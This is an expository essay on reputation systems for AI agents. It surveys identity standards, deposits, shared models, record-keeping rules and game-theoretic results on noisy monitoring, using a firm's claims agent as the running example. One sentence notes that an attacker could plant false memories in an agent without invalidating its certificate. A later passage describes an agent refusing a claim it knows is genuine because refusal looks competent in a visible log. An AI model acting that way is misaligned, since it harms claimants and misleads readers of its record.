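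A separate standard, the A2A protocol, lets agents from different vendors find one another and work together. Each agent publishes a card describing itself. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version, lists the agent's name, description, addresses, version and skills, but not its model. This omission is deliberate, since Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the examples listed under skills as closer to product copy than to documentation. Operators can sign their cards, but others still have to choose which cards to trust, as Lin (2026) points out in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

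Identity standards for payments focus on the person behind the agent. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, asks for proof of what an agent is and who deployed it, limits on what it may do, and a human who can withdraw its authority. With these, a shop could confirm that a purchase was authorized, but it would not learn how the agent bargains.

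*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that binds agents to verified people without naming them. No law requires owners to use it. One authority knows who the person is and another knows which agents share a reference number, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. The agent receives a credential stating that it is "bound to a verified principal," but the credential contains neither the person's identity nor the reference number, so a counterpart cannot tell from it whether two agents have the same owner. An owner could therefore replace an agent that has a bad reputation with another that also has a valid credential.

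Friedman and Resnick designed a scheme that closes this gap. An intermediary certifies only one permanent pseudonym per person in each community. It does this without seeing the pseudonym, using a cryptographic version of signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Members distrust anyone who lacks such a pseudonym, and nobody needs to reveal their real name.

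Some researchers try to identify the configuration itself. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a certificate lists the model's provider and version and every tool the agent may use, and changing any tool invalidates the certificate. *VET Your Agent* (2025) identifies an agent by a short code computed from a description of its configuration, so the code changes whenever the description does. The description also specifies how others can check the agent's output against it.

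| Scheme | What it identifies | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 token | A name | Model, prompt, tools, memory and owner |
| A2A agent card | A name, with skills the operator describes | Model, prompt, tools and memory |
| China's agent credential | A verified but unnamed owner | Model, prompt, tools and memory |
| Certificate in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | Model version and tools | Memory and user preferences |
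| Identity code in *VET Your Agent* | The described configuration | Whatever the description omits |

The most widely used scheme in the table, with 170,000 agents, identifies a name, so Hu and colleagues' criticism fits it well. The criticism fits the last two schemes much less, but if they give an agent a new identity after every change, each update turns an established agent into a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, an agent that deals with ten counterparts between updates loses about 5% to dues, and one that deals with four loses 14%. Owners would then have a reason to delay improvements, including security fixes.

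Memory makes it harder to decide which changes give an agent a new identity. If a change in memory counted, an agent that remembers its customers would never build up a record. If it didn't count, as in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, an attacker could plant false memories in the agent and the certificate would stay valid.

A certificate also helps only if it describes the configuration that responds to the claimant. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent infrastructure, calls for evidence that links test results to the complete configuration in service and is valid for a stated period. Whether anyone can prove that a particular model is running is a separate question.

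### Holding the owner responsible, or asking for a deposit

The obvious reply to Hu and colleagues is to attach the record to the agent's owner. Even if a firm replaced its claims agent every week, claimants could still read what the firm had done. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes as far as writing the owner's biometric data into the agent's configuration, so that the agent refuses sensitive operations for anyone else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting others see when several agents have the same owner, so that they can ignore praise those agents give one another.

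Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are easy to find. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents and the person at the top no longer understands or controls what happens below. At the extreme, some blockchain programs already control their own money, and nobody is left to punish. Lawyers have proposed a company, owned by people and run by AI systems, that could own property and be sued. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but think it would make the company accountable, not the agent.

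They make a similar point about ordinary companies, which have reputations despite having no bodies. They argue that those reputations work because shareholders lose money and executives can go to prison. But that is also true of a firm that uses a claims agent. The disagreement then depends largely on how many agents will have an identifiable owner, which the registries of 2026 don't require.

When an agent's owner is unknown, a deposit can help keep the agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* starts from the observation that a good reputation attracts business, which gives the agent more to steal. An agent might handle 100 units of its customers' money per period for a fee of 5, and be able to steal 60. A new name costs 5. Stealing then earns the agent 50 more than an honest period would, which equals ten periods' fees. If it can rebuild its business under the new name in fewer than ten periods,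 its reputation won't keep it honest.

Now the agent has to put down a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats, and tying up the money costs it 2% per period. With a deposit of 51, stealing brings 60 − 51 − 5 = 4. Honest work also brings about 4, the fee of 5 minus about 1 for the tied-up money. A smaller deposit would be enough for an agent that cares about its reputation. But the deposit costs an honest agent a fifth of its income, and somebody still has to decide whether an agent cheated.

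An entry fee needs no judge, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to stop rich members from cheating can keep poor ones out. Suppose a unit of money is worth 1 to poor members and 0.01 to rich ones. Cheating gains a member 1, and there is a 90% chance that the member will still be around to pay for another name. The fee has to be about 111 to deter the rich, but poor members expect to gain only 10 from their whole stay, so they never join. In a market for agents, a fee that deterred a large company could exclude most private users.

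Hu and colleagues grant that high enough deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that deposits replace reputation with economic regulation and don't stop owners from changing an agent's configuration. This objection is weak in the claims example, because a firm that forfeits a bond whenever it pays is believable when it says it won't pay, regardless of its history or the model it runs.

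### When many agents run the same model

Copying can also spread a reputation. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products used one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. If two firms' agents run the same model, claimants can learn something about one firm from the other's concession.

How much one agent's record reveals about another depends on how alike the two agents are. The earlier claimant puts the chance that firm B's agent refuses at 0.55, because the agent is equally likely to refuse every demand or only one in ten. The claimant now reads that firm A, which uses the same model, has paid. B's chance of refusing falls to 0.1 if both agents certainly follow the same policy, and stays at 0.55 if they have nothing in common. The claimant makes a demand of B once it thinks there is more than a 48% chance that the policies are the same, because B's chance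 of refusing is then below one third. This applies whether B has a perfect record of refusals under other conditions or no record at all.

Firms that share a policy also share the cost of conceding, though not evenly. Suppose 100 firms use identical claims agents, each firm expects ten more claimants, and every claimant reads the same log. A recorded payment raises the probability that each later claimant will demand 1 by 0.1. A firm that pays loses 1 immediately and an expected 1 to its own later claimants. Refusing would cost it 3, so it pays. The expected cost to all 100 firms is 101, of which the other firms bear 99. A company that ran all 100 agents would bear the full 101, so it would refuse.

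A reputation for refusing would spread in the same way. If claimants were certain that all 100 firms had the same policy, and initially thought there was a 1% chance that the policy was to refuse everything, four disputes would be enough to establish the reputation for every firm. That would cost 12, instead of up to 1,200 if each firm built its reputation separately. But each firm would prefer another to go through those disputes, and a single payment by any firm would destroy the reputation for all of them. The agent's developer may be the only party with a reason to care about the total cost, since its customers bear it. It might therefore train the agent to refuse more often than any single firm would choose.

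Claimants can't be sure that two agents behave alike, because the firms may have written different prompts. They also can't be sure that two names belong to different agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that no current standard guarantees this, and suggests fingerprints of the underlying model as one possible way to tell agents apart.

If claimants could recognize a model by its behavior, changing names would help an owner less. A firm that paid too often and then registered under a new name would keep part of its old reputation unless it also changed the model or the prompt. Claimants could also subscribe to the same model and test demands on it, though they would have to guess what instructions the firm had given it.

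## Whether records should show actions only or also the circumstances

Even a log that describes the right agent can mislead its readers. An entry that reads "paid" may mean that a firm gave in to pressure or that it settled a debt it owed. If readers can't tell which, a firm that pays an honest claim looks as easy to pressure as one that pays an extortionist.

Suppose again that the firm paid in six of its last ten disputes and refused in four. One version of the log lists only these results. Another also records whether each claimant had proof, and shows that the firm paid only the six who did.

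| | Log shows results only | Log also shows proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant with proof | Expects −0.2, makes no demand | Expects about +1, makes a demand |
| Claimant without proof | Expects −0.2, makes no demand | Expects about −2, makes no demand |

The shorter log deters honest claimants as well as cheats. If it showed three refusals instead of four, it would encourage both, and the claimant without proof would end up in a dispute.

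The two versions also give the firm different reasons to pay. In the earlier example, a visible payment made each of 1,000 later readers 0.1 likelier to demand 1, so paying cost the firm 101 and refusing cost 3. Now suppose that only 100 of those readers have sound claims, and that the log shows the firm paid because the claim was sound. Only those 100 have reason to be encouraged by the payment, so paying costs 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 11. Readers can also see when the firm refuses a sound claim. If that makes each of the 1,000 readers 0.02 likelier to take business worth 0.5 elsewhere, refusing costs 3 + 10, or 13, so the firm pays. Paying a claim that the log shows to be invented could still cost 101.

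### Image scoring

Biologists have studied the same problem in a simpler setting, where people decide whether to help strangers. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, let players meet in random pairs. One player, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Each player's score starts at 0, rises by 1 when they help as a donor, and falls by 1 when they refuse. Each player has a threshold and helps only those whose score is at least that high.

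Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players in a model where helping had a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 1. Players took part in 2.5 meetings on average and then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, so they all helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. Cooperation was less stable when a few offspring took up random strategies. Players who helped everyone became common by chance, which allowed players who never helped to invade. Stricter players then drove those out, and the cycle began again. In a simplified version of the model, cooperation is stable only if the chance of knowing another player's score exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), which is 10% with these numbers.

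Image scoring can penalize players for refusing to help those with bad scores, a flaw its proponents acknowledge. Suppose a player with a score of 0 meets someone with a score of −1 and refuses to help, as the strategy requires. Her own score falls to −1. If the next donor she meets helps only players with scores of at least 0, she loses a benefit of 1 after saving only 0.1, so she would have done better to help. A results-only log has a similar flaw, because a firm's refusal to pay an invented claim looks just like a refusal to pay its debts.

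Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, give two conditions that explain why a rule that ignores the partner's reputation can't work reliably. Both concern the value of having a good reputation instead of a bad one, *v*, multiplied by how much helping, compared with refusing, raises the chance of a good reputation. When the partner has a good reputation, this product must be greater than *c*, what the donor gives up by helping, or donors won't help. When the partner has a bad reputation, it must be less than *c*, or donors will help cheats too. A rule that ignores the partner's reputation gives the same product in both cases, so it can't meet both conditions.

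Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) object in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that image scoring can at best make donors indifferent between helping and refusing. Donors then have no positive reason to help good partners and refuse bad ones, so the equilibrium is weak.

### Judging an act by whom it affects

The obvious fix is to judge a refusal by who was refused, as Kandori does with his labels. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a similar rule, called standing, which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes. Players lose their good standing only by failing to help someone else in good standing. Other theorists have proposed different rules for judging someone who deals with a bad partner.

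| Rule | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Better score | Worse score |
| Standing | No penalty | No penalty |
| Stern judging | Bad reputation | Good reputation |
| Staying | No change | No change |

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that the third rule emerged from a simulation of natural selection among groups. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed the fourth, in which observers don't judge how people treat someone with a bad reputation.

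If the "bad partner" were a claimant with an invented claim, both rules would let the firm refuse without harming its reputation, but stern judging would also give it a bad reputation for paying. If ten business partners each responded to a payment by withdrawing trade worth 0.5, paying would cost the firm 6 and refusing 3, so the firm would refuse, and cheats who knew this would leave it alone. But stern judging punishes victims of extortion who pay, which gives them a strong reason to hide the payment.

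Standing rules require a lot of information. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Bob, a reader has to know Bob's standing, which may depend on whether he was right to refuse Carol, which depends on Carol's standing, and so on. If every agent has had ten earlier dealings, a reader who goes back three steps has to check 10 + 100 + 1,000 records. Clark and colleagues conclude in the 2020 paper that many groups probably can't get this information unless they have a central record-keeper or can physically mark people in bad standing. A registry of agents could store each agent's current label, as in Kandori's model, and spare readers the search, but all readers would then depend on the registry's judgment.

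### How much context is enough

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, show that much less context can be enough. They distinguish two kinds of record. A first-order record contains only an agent's own past actions. A second-order record also contains what each partner did to the agent, but nothing about how those partners had treated others. (Biologists usually call a rule second-order if it takes the partner's reputation into account, which requires more information.)

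Clark and colleagues model a very large population whose members meet at random and choose their actions at the same time, each seeing only the other's record. They ask what is possible when members live for a long time and records contain few errors. They consider only strict equilibria, in which every player does worse by departing from the expected behavior, so nobody has to be indifferent between actions, as players must be in image scoring.

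With second-order records, any action can become the norm if everyone who follows it gets more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes cooperation. Players in good standing cooperate with one another, and both players defect if either is in bad standing. Players keep their good standing if both cooperate or both defect, and lose it after any other outcome. They regain it after a set number of rounds in which both sides defect.

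A record that shows both players' actions works without a long search through other players' records, because someone in bad standing always defects. If Ann's record shows that she and Bob both defected, a reader can infer that she had a good reason, without looking up Bob. If it shows that she defected while Bob cooperated, she cheated him. A player who cooperates with a defector also loses standing, as under stern judging.

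### When actions alone are enough

With first-order records, cooperation depends on the payoffs. Clark and colleagues scale the payoffs of every prisoner's dilemma so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra gain from cheating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets −*l*, where *l* is the loss from being cheated.

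Under a first-order record, every defection carries the same penalty, whoever the partner was. The penalty has to be greater than *g*, or players will defect against cooperators. It also has to be less than *l*, or players will cooperate even with defectors to protect their records. Both are possible only if *g* is less than *l*. Otherwise, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to always defect.

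Many familiar examples fail this test. In Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, where each player either gives the other 3 or takes 1, *g* and *l* are both 0.5. They are equal whenever a player gives up the same amount by helping, whatever the partner does. Price competition can pass the test. Suppose two shops each charge either 10 or 6 for an item that one customer wants, and split the sale equally if their prices match. Then *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 1.5, so first-order records could help the shops keep prices high, at the customer's expense.

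Even when *g* is less than *l*, cooperation also requires either that *g* be less than 1 or that *l* be greater than *g* + *g*². Clark and colleagues prove this for equilibria in which two partners never settle on an outcome when both would do better in another equilibrium of their encounter. As *g* rises past 1, the value that *l* must exceed jumps from about 1 to about 2.

| *g* | *l* | Can first-order records sustain full cooperation? | Share cooperating under a fixed limit on defections |
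|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | No, *l* is less than *g* | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes, *g* is less than 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes, *g* is less than 1 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 2 | No, *l* is less than 3.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | Yes, *l* is greater than 3.75 | 0 |

The case in the bottom row works only if some players cooperate with everyone, including partners who are about to cheat them. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. In the equilibrium they construct, newcomers defect until their records show a certain number of defections, then cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate. After a further number of recorded defections they become supercooperators, and one more makes them defect for life. Supercooperators therefore have the most to lose from another recorded defection, so they are willing to bear the loss *l* to avoid one.

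This helps everyone else, even though it seems to reward cheats. Supercooperators get new bad entries only through errors, so few of them become permanent defectors. With fewer defectors around, other players defect in self-defense less often, and their records stay good for longer too. With *g* = 1.5 and *l* = 4, supercooperators have to make up more than a third of the population for a good record to be worth protecting, but less than 40%, or a newcomer would do better by cheating for life. Owners of agents seem unlikely to settle on this arrangement by themselves.

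The last column of the table comes from the 2020 paper, which studies a simpler record that only counts a player's defections. Two players cooperate as long as both their counts are below a limit, and a player who reaches the limit is in bad standing forever. The limit can't be too low, because errors would eventually put every honest player in bad standing, or too high, because a player with a clean record could then defect many times without losing good standing. With long lives and few errors, the best such rule keeps a share *l*/(1 + *l*) of the population cooperating if *g* is less than that share, and nobody otherwise. The 2021 paper reaches the full cooperation in the middle column with strategies that also use the order of a player's actions, but it reports very similar results for strategies that only count how often a player took each action.

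All of these results assume players can't edit their records. Pei found that when players can erase entries, cooperation survives only in the opposite case, where *g* is greater than *l*.

### Refusing without cheating

First-order records, which show only actions, work better when players can punish a partner without gaining from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, players punish a cheat by defecting, which is the same action as cheating. Suppose either player can instead walk away, leaving both with a payoff of 0.2. Walking away hurts a partner who expected 1, but nobody is tempted to do it to a cooperator. The record then has to mark only cheating, and readers can ignore every walkout without asking whether it was justified. The Maghribi merchants did something similar when they punished a dishonest agent by refusing to hire him rather than by cheating him.

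A firm that faces a demand cannot walk away, but it might make its refusals less suspicious. Clark and colleagues mention players who visibly give up some of their own payoff when they punish. A firm could refuse a claim and give the disputed sum to charity, so that refusing saves it no money. This would solve only part of the problem, because the refusal would still deter later claimants, including honest ones.

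The claims example also differs from the model in that the claimant moves first and the firm responds. Clark and colleagues point out that if one player can act before the other has a chance to respond, neither first-order nor second-order records can sustain a better outcome than a single encounter would, at least in strict equilibria. If records can also reflect the partner's own record, their strategies for second-order records work again, whatever the order of moves. For claims, a log would therefore have to show both that the firm refused and whether the claimant was in good standing at the time. Actions alone are enough when only one side can cheat, as when a buyer pays in advance and the seller may send poor goods, but in a dispute over a claim, the claimant may be lying and the firm may be refusing to pay what it owes.

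### The limits of full context

Recording the circumstances of an action helps only if readers use them. In the 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues classify Airbnb's ratings as second-order because users can look up what a host or guest said about earlier partners. In 2020, they had grouped Airbnb with eBay as a first-order system because the summary scores depend only on the person's own behavior. Which classification is right depends on whether users look beyond the summary scores.

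Software could make it easier to take circumstances into account. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a learning program in a population that judged it by standing or stern judging. The program had to infer the others' rules from their public behavior, and it achieved 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Other learning methods ended up treating every partner alike. Language models may need prompting, though. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested two, and both judged others much as image scoring does until they received background on social norms.

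Records of circumstances also depend on honest reporting. Clark and colleagues argue that first-order information is easy to collect because people who report only what their partner did have no reason to lie. But a firm that refused a sound claim has a reason to report that the claim was unsound. An automatic log can record both sides' messages without relying on either side's account, but it can't establish whether a parcel arrived late.

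If the log includes the evidence, readers have to judge it themselves. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that publishing reasons works well when outsiders can recognize good reasoning, but that outsiders are often judging experts who understand things they don't. Even with a complete log of disputes about faulty turbine blades, most readers might not be able to tell who was right. Firms would then have a reason to record arguments that persuade laypeople, whether or not those arguments had decided the case.

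Recording more context also reduces privacy. A second-order record of the firm always shows what its claimants did, and evidence about a claim may include medical reports or business contracts. An arbitrator could check the evidence and publish only whether the claim was sound. This would keep the claimant's documents private and save readers from checking them, but the log would be reliable only if the arbitrator was.

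An agent that knows others will read its log may choose actions that look good to them. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2004) distinguishes between seeing an expert's action and seeing its consequences. In its model, an expert whose actions are visible may ignore useful private information and do what people expect a competent expert to do. Suppose nine in ten claims of a certain kind are false, and a firm's agent has good evidence that the claim it is handling is genuine. If readers see only the decision, refusing looks competent, so the agent may refuse. The claimant gets the wrong answer, and readers learn little about the agent, because a worse agent would also have refused.

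*Costly transparency*, a 2012 paper in the Journal of Public Economics, goes further and finds that an employer who already has a strong view of what is probably right should see either the expert's action or its consequences, but never both. Both models concern an employer who benefits from good decisions. A firm's owner does, but a claimant looking for an easy target does not. The owner might therefore want a shorter log than claimants do, even if the firm has nothing to hide.

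## How the accuracy of records decides whether a reputation lasts

The logs so far have been correct, even when they left out the circumstances, but real records contain mistakes. A clerk may enter a refusal as a payment, or a bank may refund a customer by accident. Monitoring is exact (game theorists usually say "perfect") when the record always shows what a player did, and noisy ("imperfect") when the record can misstate it. Noise does little harm to a firm building a reputation, but it can stop the firm from keeping one.

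### Building a reputation despite errors

Suppose the log records 5% of refusals as payments and 5% of payments as refusals. Even a firm that refuses every demand will then appear to have paid in about one dispute in twenty, so a single recorded payment no longer proves that the firm is ordinary. The 1989 argument that claimants give up after four refusals must therefore be revised.

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) shows that if readers can work out from enough entries how a player behaves, a patient player still does about as well as if it could publicly commit itself. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents a newer proof by the economist Olivier Gossner, which also gives a limit on how long the readers' learning takes.

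The proof bounds the total error in readers' predictions of the next entry. If the log shows a refusal with probability *r* and readers expect one with probability *s*, their expected error is the relative entropy *r* ln(*r*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*)), which is zero when *s* equals *r*. If readers start with a belief *μ* that the firm is committed, and the firm behaves exactly as a committed one would, their expected errors over all later encounters add up to at most ln(1/*μ*). The total is limited because readers give the right prediction some weight from the start, and each surprise increases that weight.

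In the claims example, a claimant makes a demand only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below one third, so it expects the log to show a refusal at most 35% of the time. If the firm always refuses, the log shows a refusal 95% of the time. The claimant's prediction error is therefore at least 0.82 for each demand. If claimants start with a 1% belief that the firm always refuses, these errors can add up to at most ln(100), or 4.6, so the firm faces at most 5.6 demands on average. The same calculation works for other error rates in the log.

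| Share of entries that are wrong | Most demands a firm faces, on average, if it always refuses | Cost of the disputes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 17 |
| 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 40% | 129 | 387 |

A firm with 1,000 claimants still to come would lose 1,000 by paying them all, so refusing to pay is worthwhile even when 40% of the entries in the record are wrong.

Noise can increase the gain from having a reputation. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, a firm chooses between high and low effort, and customers see a good result two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort. If everyone knows the firm is ordinary, the only outcome that survives a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium is low effort forever, and the firm earns 1 per period. If customers think the firm might be one that always chooses high effort, a patient firm earns almost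 2. If customers could observe effort exactly, a patient firm could earn almost 2 in some equilibria even if they knew it was ordinary.

### What one recorded concession does

Now suppose claimants know that an ordinary firm gives in to about one demand in six. With the 5% error rate, its log shows a payment in 20% of disputes, compared with 5% for a committed firm. A recorded payment therefore multiplies the odds against commitment by 4. A recorded refusal multiplies the odds in favor of commitment by only 95/80, or about 1.19, so it takes about eight recorded refusals to offset one recorded payment.

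| Claimants' belief that the firm is committed | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| After one payment in the noisy log | 20% | 96% |
| After eight further refusals | 50% | 99% |
| After one payment in an exact log | 0% | 0% |
| After eight further refusals | 0% | 0% |

With an exact log, a single payment still ends a firm's reputation for good. This threat can keep an ordinary firm from ever paying, so its reputation may last.

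A payment damages a firm's reputation less when the log is noisy, and this is a weakness because the firm will be tempted to pay again. If claimants are 99% sure that a firm is committed, it can pay a demand, save 2, and still leave them 96% sure. Over twenty disputes, a typical ordinary firm has four recorded payments and sixteen refusals, which cuts the odds that it is committed to about a sixteenth of what they were. A truly committed firm typically has one recorded payment and nineteen refusals, which raises those odds more than sixfold.

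### Why the reputation wears out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that this temptation eventually destroys an ordinary player's reputation. Their result requires that every kind of entry be possible whatever the player does, so no single entry proves what it did. Any fixed behavior must be identifiable in the long run from how often each entry appears. Readers must have only one best response to the committed player's behavior, and an ordinary player facing that response must prefer to behave differently. The player must remain either committed or ordinary permanently, and must care somewhat less about later encounters than earlier ones.

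Under these conditions, in every Nash equilibrium, readers of an ordinary player's record become almost certain in the end that it is ordinary. The proof assumes the opposite and arrives at a contradiction:

1. Suppose readers never give up the idea that the firm may be committed. Their belief must still settle down at some level, because a belief that follows Bayes' rule can't swing back and forth forever.
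2. Once it has settled, new entries hardly change it. Readers must therefore expect the same entries from an ordinary firm as from a committed one, and so the same behavior.
3. They respond to the firm as if it were committed, whatever the next few entries show.
4. The firm realizes this. Departing from the committed behavior now brings a gain and costs almost nothing in the near future, so it departs.
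5. Readers know the equilibrium and expect the firm to depart. But in step 2 they expected it to behave like a committed firm, which is a contradiction.

This result may not apply to a reputation for refusing every demand if that reputation deters everyone. When no demands arrive, being ready to refuse costs the firm nothing, so it has no reason to change its behavior, and the log gives readers no new evidence. The result does apply if some claimants make demands anyway, perhaps because they never read logs. Each refusal then costs the firm 2 more than paying, and each dispute adds evidence to the log.

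A patient firm can profit from a reputation that is bound to disappear. Fudenberg and Levine fix what readers believe at the start and ask what a sufficiently patient firm earns from then on, while Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and ask what happens after a very long time. Suppose each encounter counts 99% as much as the one before. Paying everyone then loses 100 in present terms, and forty disputes in a row lose about 99. With 5% errors, the limit on demands reaches forty when claimants put the chance of commitment at about one in 180 trillion. If they start by putting that chance at 1%, it falls this low after about 200 disputes at the typical rate of decline in the example. From then on, the guarantee is worth nothing to the firm.

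Cripps and colleagues justify studying the long run by arguing that an outsider often can't tell how old a relationship is. Software may also reach the long run quickly. A claims department might need years to get through 200 disputes that its agent could handle in a day.

### When the agent can't see what others think of it

Step 4 of the proof is easiest if the firm knows what claimants believe. A firm whose counterparts keep private notes may not know when it would lose little by making a concession. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that the reputation disappears anyway. If a counterpart's private notes lead it to act as if it were convinced of something important about the firm, the firm eventually becomes convinced that the counterpart has such notes, without ever seeing them.

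Their result also covers a counterpart who keeps coming back, such as a company whose agent files thousands of claims. They find that the same limit on how long the reputation can survive applies in every equilibrium, so an ordinary agent can't count on a favorable equilibrium to preserve its reputation.

### Readers who expect too much

In all of these results, readers know how often a committed agent's record contains an error. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, asks what happens if readers are slightly wrong about that rate. In the claims example, a firm's log can show anything from 5% payments, if the firm always refuses, to 95%, if it always pays. If claimants think that a committed firm's log would show only 4%, nothing the firm does can produce such a log.

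Vong proves that a patient ordinary player then earns no more than it could if everyone knew it was ordinary, however small the mistake. Whatever the firm does, its log differs from the one claimants expect of a committed firm, so evidence against commitment keeps building. If the firm always refuses and claimants expect it to, the odds of commitment fall tenfold about every 1,900 disputes. A very patient firm gets nearly all its income after those odds have collapsed, though a firm that expects only a few hundred disputes would be barely affected.

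Underestimating the log's accuracy does less harm. If claimants think a committed firm's log would show 6% payments, the firm can match that rate by paying about one demand in ninety. Vong shows that reputation effects then survive, and that the firm builds a reputation for this slightly softer behavior. A shared registry could prevent both mistakes by publishing the true error rate of its logs.

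### Agents that change

Reputations last longer in models that keep readers uncertain, for example by letting the player change. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a long-lived player who may be replaced at any time without anyone noticing.

Suppose that after each encounter there is a one in 1,000 chance that new managers take over the firm, and that 1% of new managers are committed to refusing every demand. However bad the firm's log is, the next claimant must allow for a one in 100,000 chance that such managers have just arrived. With a 5% error rate, an ordinary firm that starts refusing now will face, on average, at most about 15 demands from the next 1,000 claimants. That costs about 46, compared with 1,000 for paying them all. The firm can start refusing again at any time, so its reputation never completely loses its effect.

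Replacement must be rare enough for the log to remain informative. In this example, the guarantee is better than paying everyone only if the chance of replacement is below about 24% per encounter. Ekmekci and colleagues find that replacement can sustain a reputation while leaving the log informative if encounters are very frequent, because many encounters then happen between one replacement and the next. In their model, an occasional unnoticed replacement sustains the reputation, whereas Hu and colleagues treat the ease of replacing an AI model as a reason why agents can't carry one.

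Mailath and Samuelson describe a related effect in a market where some firms are competent and others inept. A competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept. If firms never change, customers become so sure of its competence that it no longer profits from working hard. It has a reason to continue if customers always worry that it might have become inept.

### Records that forget, and ratings that hide

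Showing readers less of the record can also preserve doubt. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which customers see only a firm's most recent choices, say the last ten. The record is exact, and a committed firm always delivers the same good quality. While a bad entry is still visible, an ordinary firm chooses at random between good quality and the worst. Once all ten visible entries are good, it delivers the worst quality and has to start rebuilding. Customers who see a clean record can't tell whether the firm is committed or about to cheat them. If the visible record is long enough, a patient firm earns nearly as much after any history as it would by committing itself.

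In the claims example, a log that shows only the last ten disputes would limit the harm from a concession, because the firm could remove the payment from view with ten refusals, at an extra cost of 20. A complete and exact log would show the payment forever. In the model, customers bear the losses from this leniency each time the firm cheats.

*Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) models a rating agency that sees a seller's full, noisy record and publishes one of a few ratings. Buyers see only the latest rating. They should trust a seller with a high rating, while a low rating marks a period of punishment, which happens rarely. Buyers never learn enough to tell whether a highly rated seller is committed or an ordinary one in good standing, so the threat of a low rating remains effective. A patient seller can then earn almost the commitment payoff after every history.

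These ratings help the seller only because buyers think the seller might be committed. Mailath and Samuelson note that if everyone knows the seller is ordinary, the agency can't raise the seller's earnings above the limit that applies without an agency. Ekmekci also constructs ratings that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so it matters who designs the ratings.

A reputation may also last because readers reason too simply. In a model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, customers assume that a firm acts well with some fixed probability, which they estimate by counting its past actions. The firm acts well just often enough to keep their estimate on the favorable side of their threshold. The claimant who read ten disputes, found four refusals and took 0.4 as the chance of another reasoned in much the same way. A firm that meets only such claimants can deter everyone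 who reads the log by refusing slightly more than a third of demands, which costs it about 1.7 per demand, compared with 3 for always refusing.

### Which result applies to AI agents

An automatic log of messages and payments contains no clerical errors, so the results for exact monitoring apply to an AI agent committed to one fixed action. But Cripps and colleagues point out that an exact record is effectively a noisy one if a committed player acts partly at random. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so even an agent firmly instructed not to pay might sometimes do so.

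| What the agent is committed to | What one payment in an exact log proves | What happens to an ordinary agent's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every demand | The agent isn't committed | It can last, but one payment ends it |
| Refuse 95% of demands, at random | Very little | It wears out if demands keep coming |
| Refuse invented claims and pay sound ones | Very little, if the log omits the evidence | It depends on which refusals are cheaper |

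The bottom row probably describes most commercial agents. Readers can see exactly what such an agent did, but not how good the claim was, what was at stake, or what the dispute would have cost the owner. Luo and Wolitzky (2025) analyse this situation in *Marginal Reputation*.

In one of their examples, a defender faces a series of opponents who each behave peacefully or attack. The defender gets a warning signal that is right, say, 90% of the time, and either fights or does nothing. Later opponents see whether it fought but not the signal. The defender wants a reputation for fighting only when attacked. Its log would show some fights and some inaction, but a defender that fought at random could have the same log, and random fighting deters nobody. The 1992 result therefore guarantees the defender only about 0.1, on a scale where doing nothing after a peaceful signal is worth 1.

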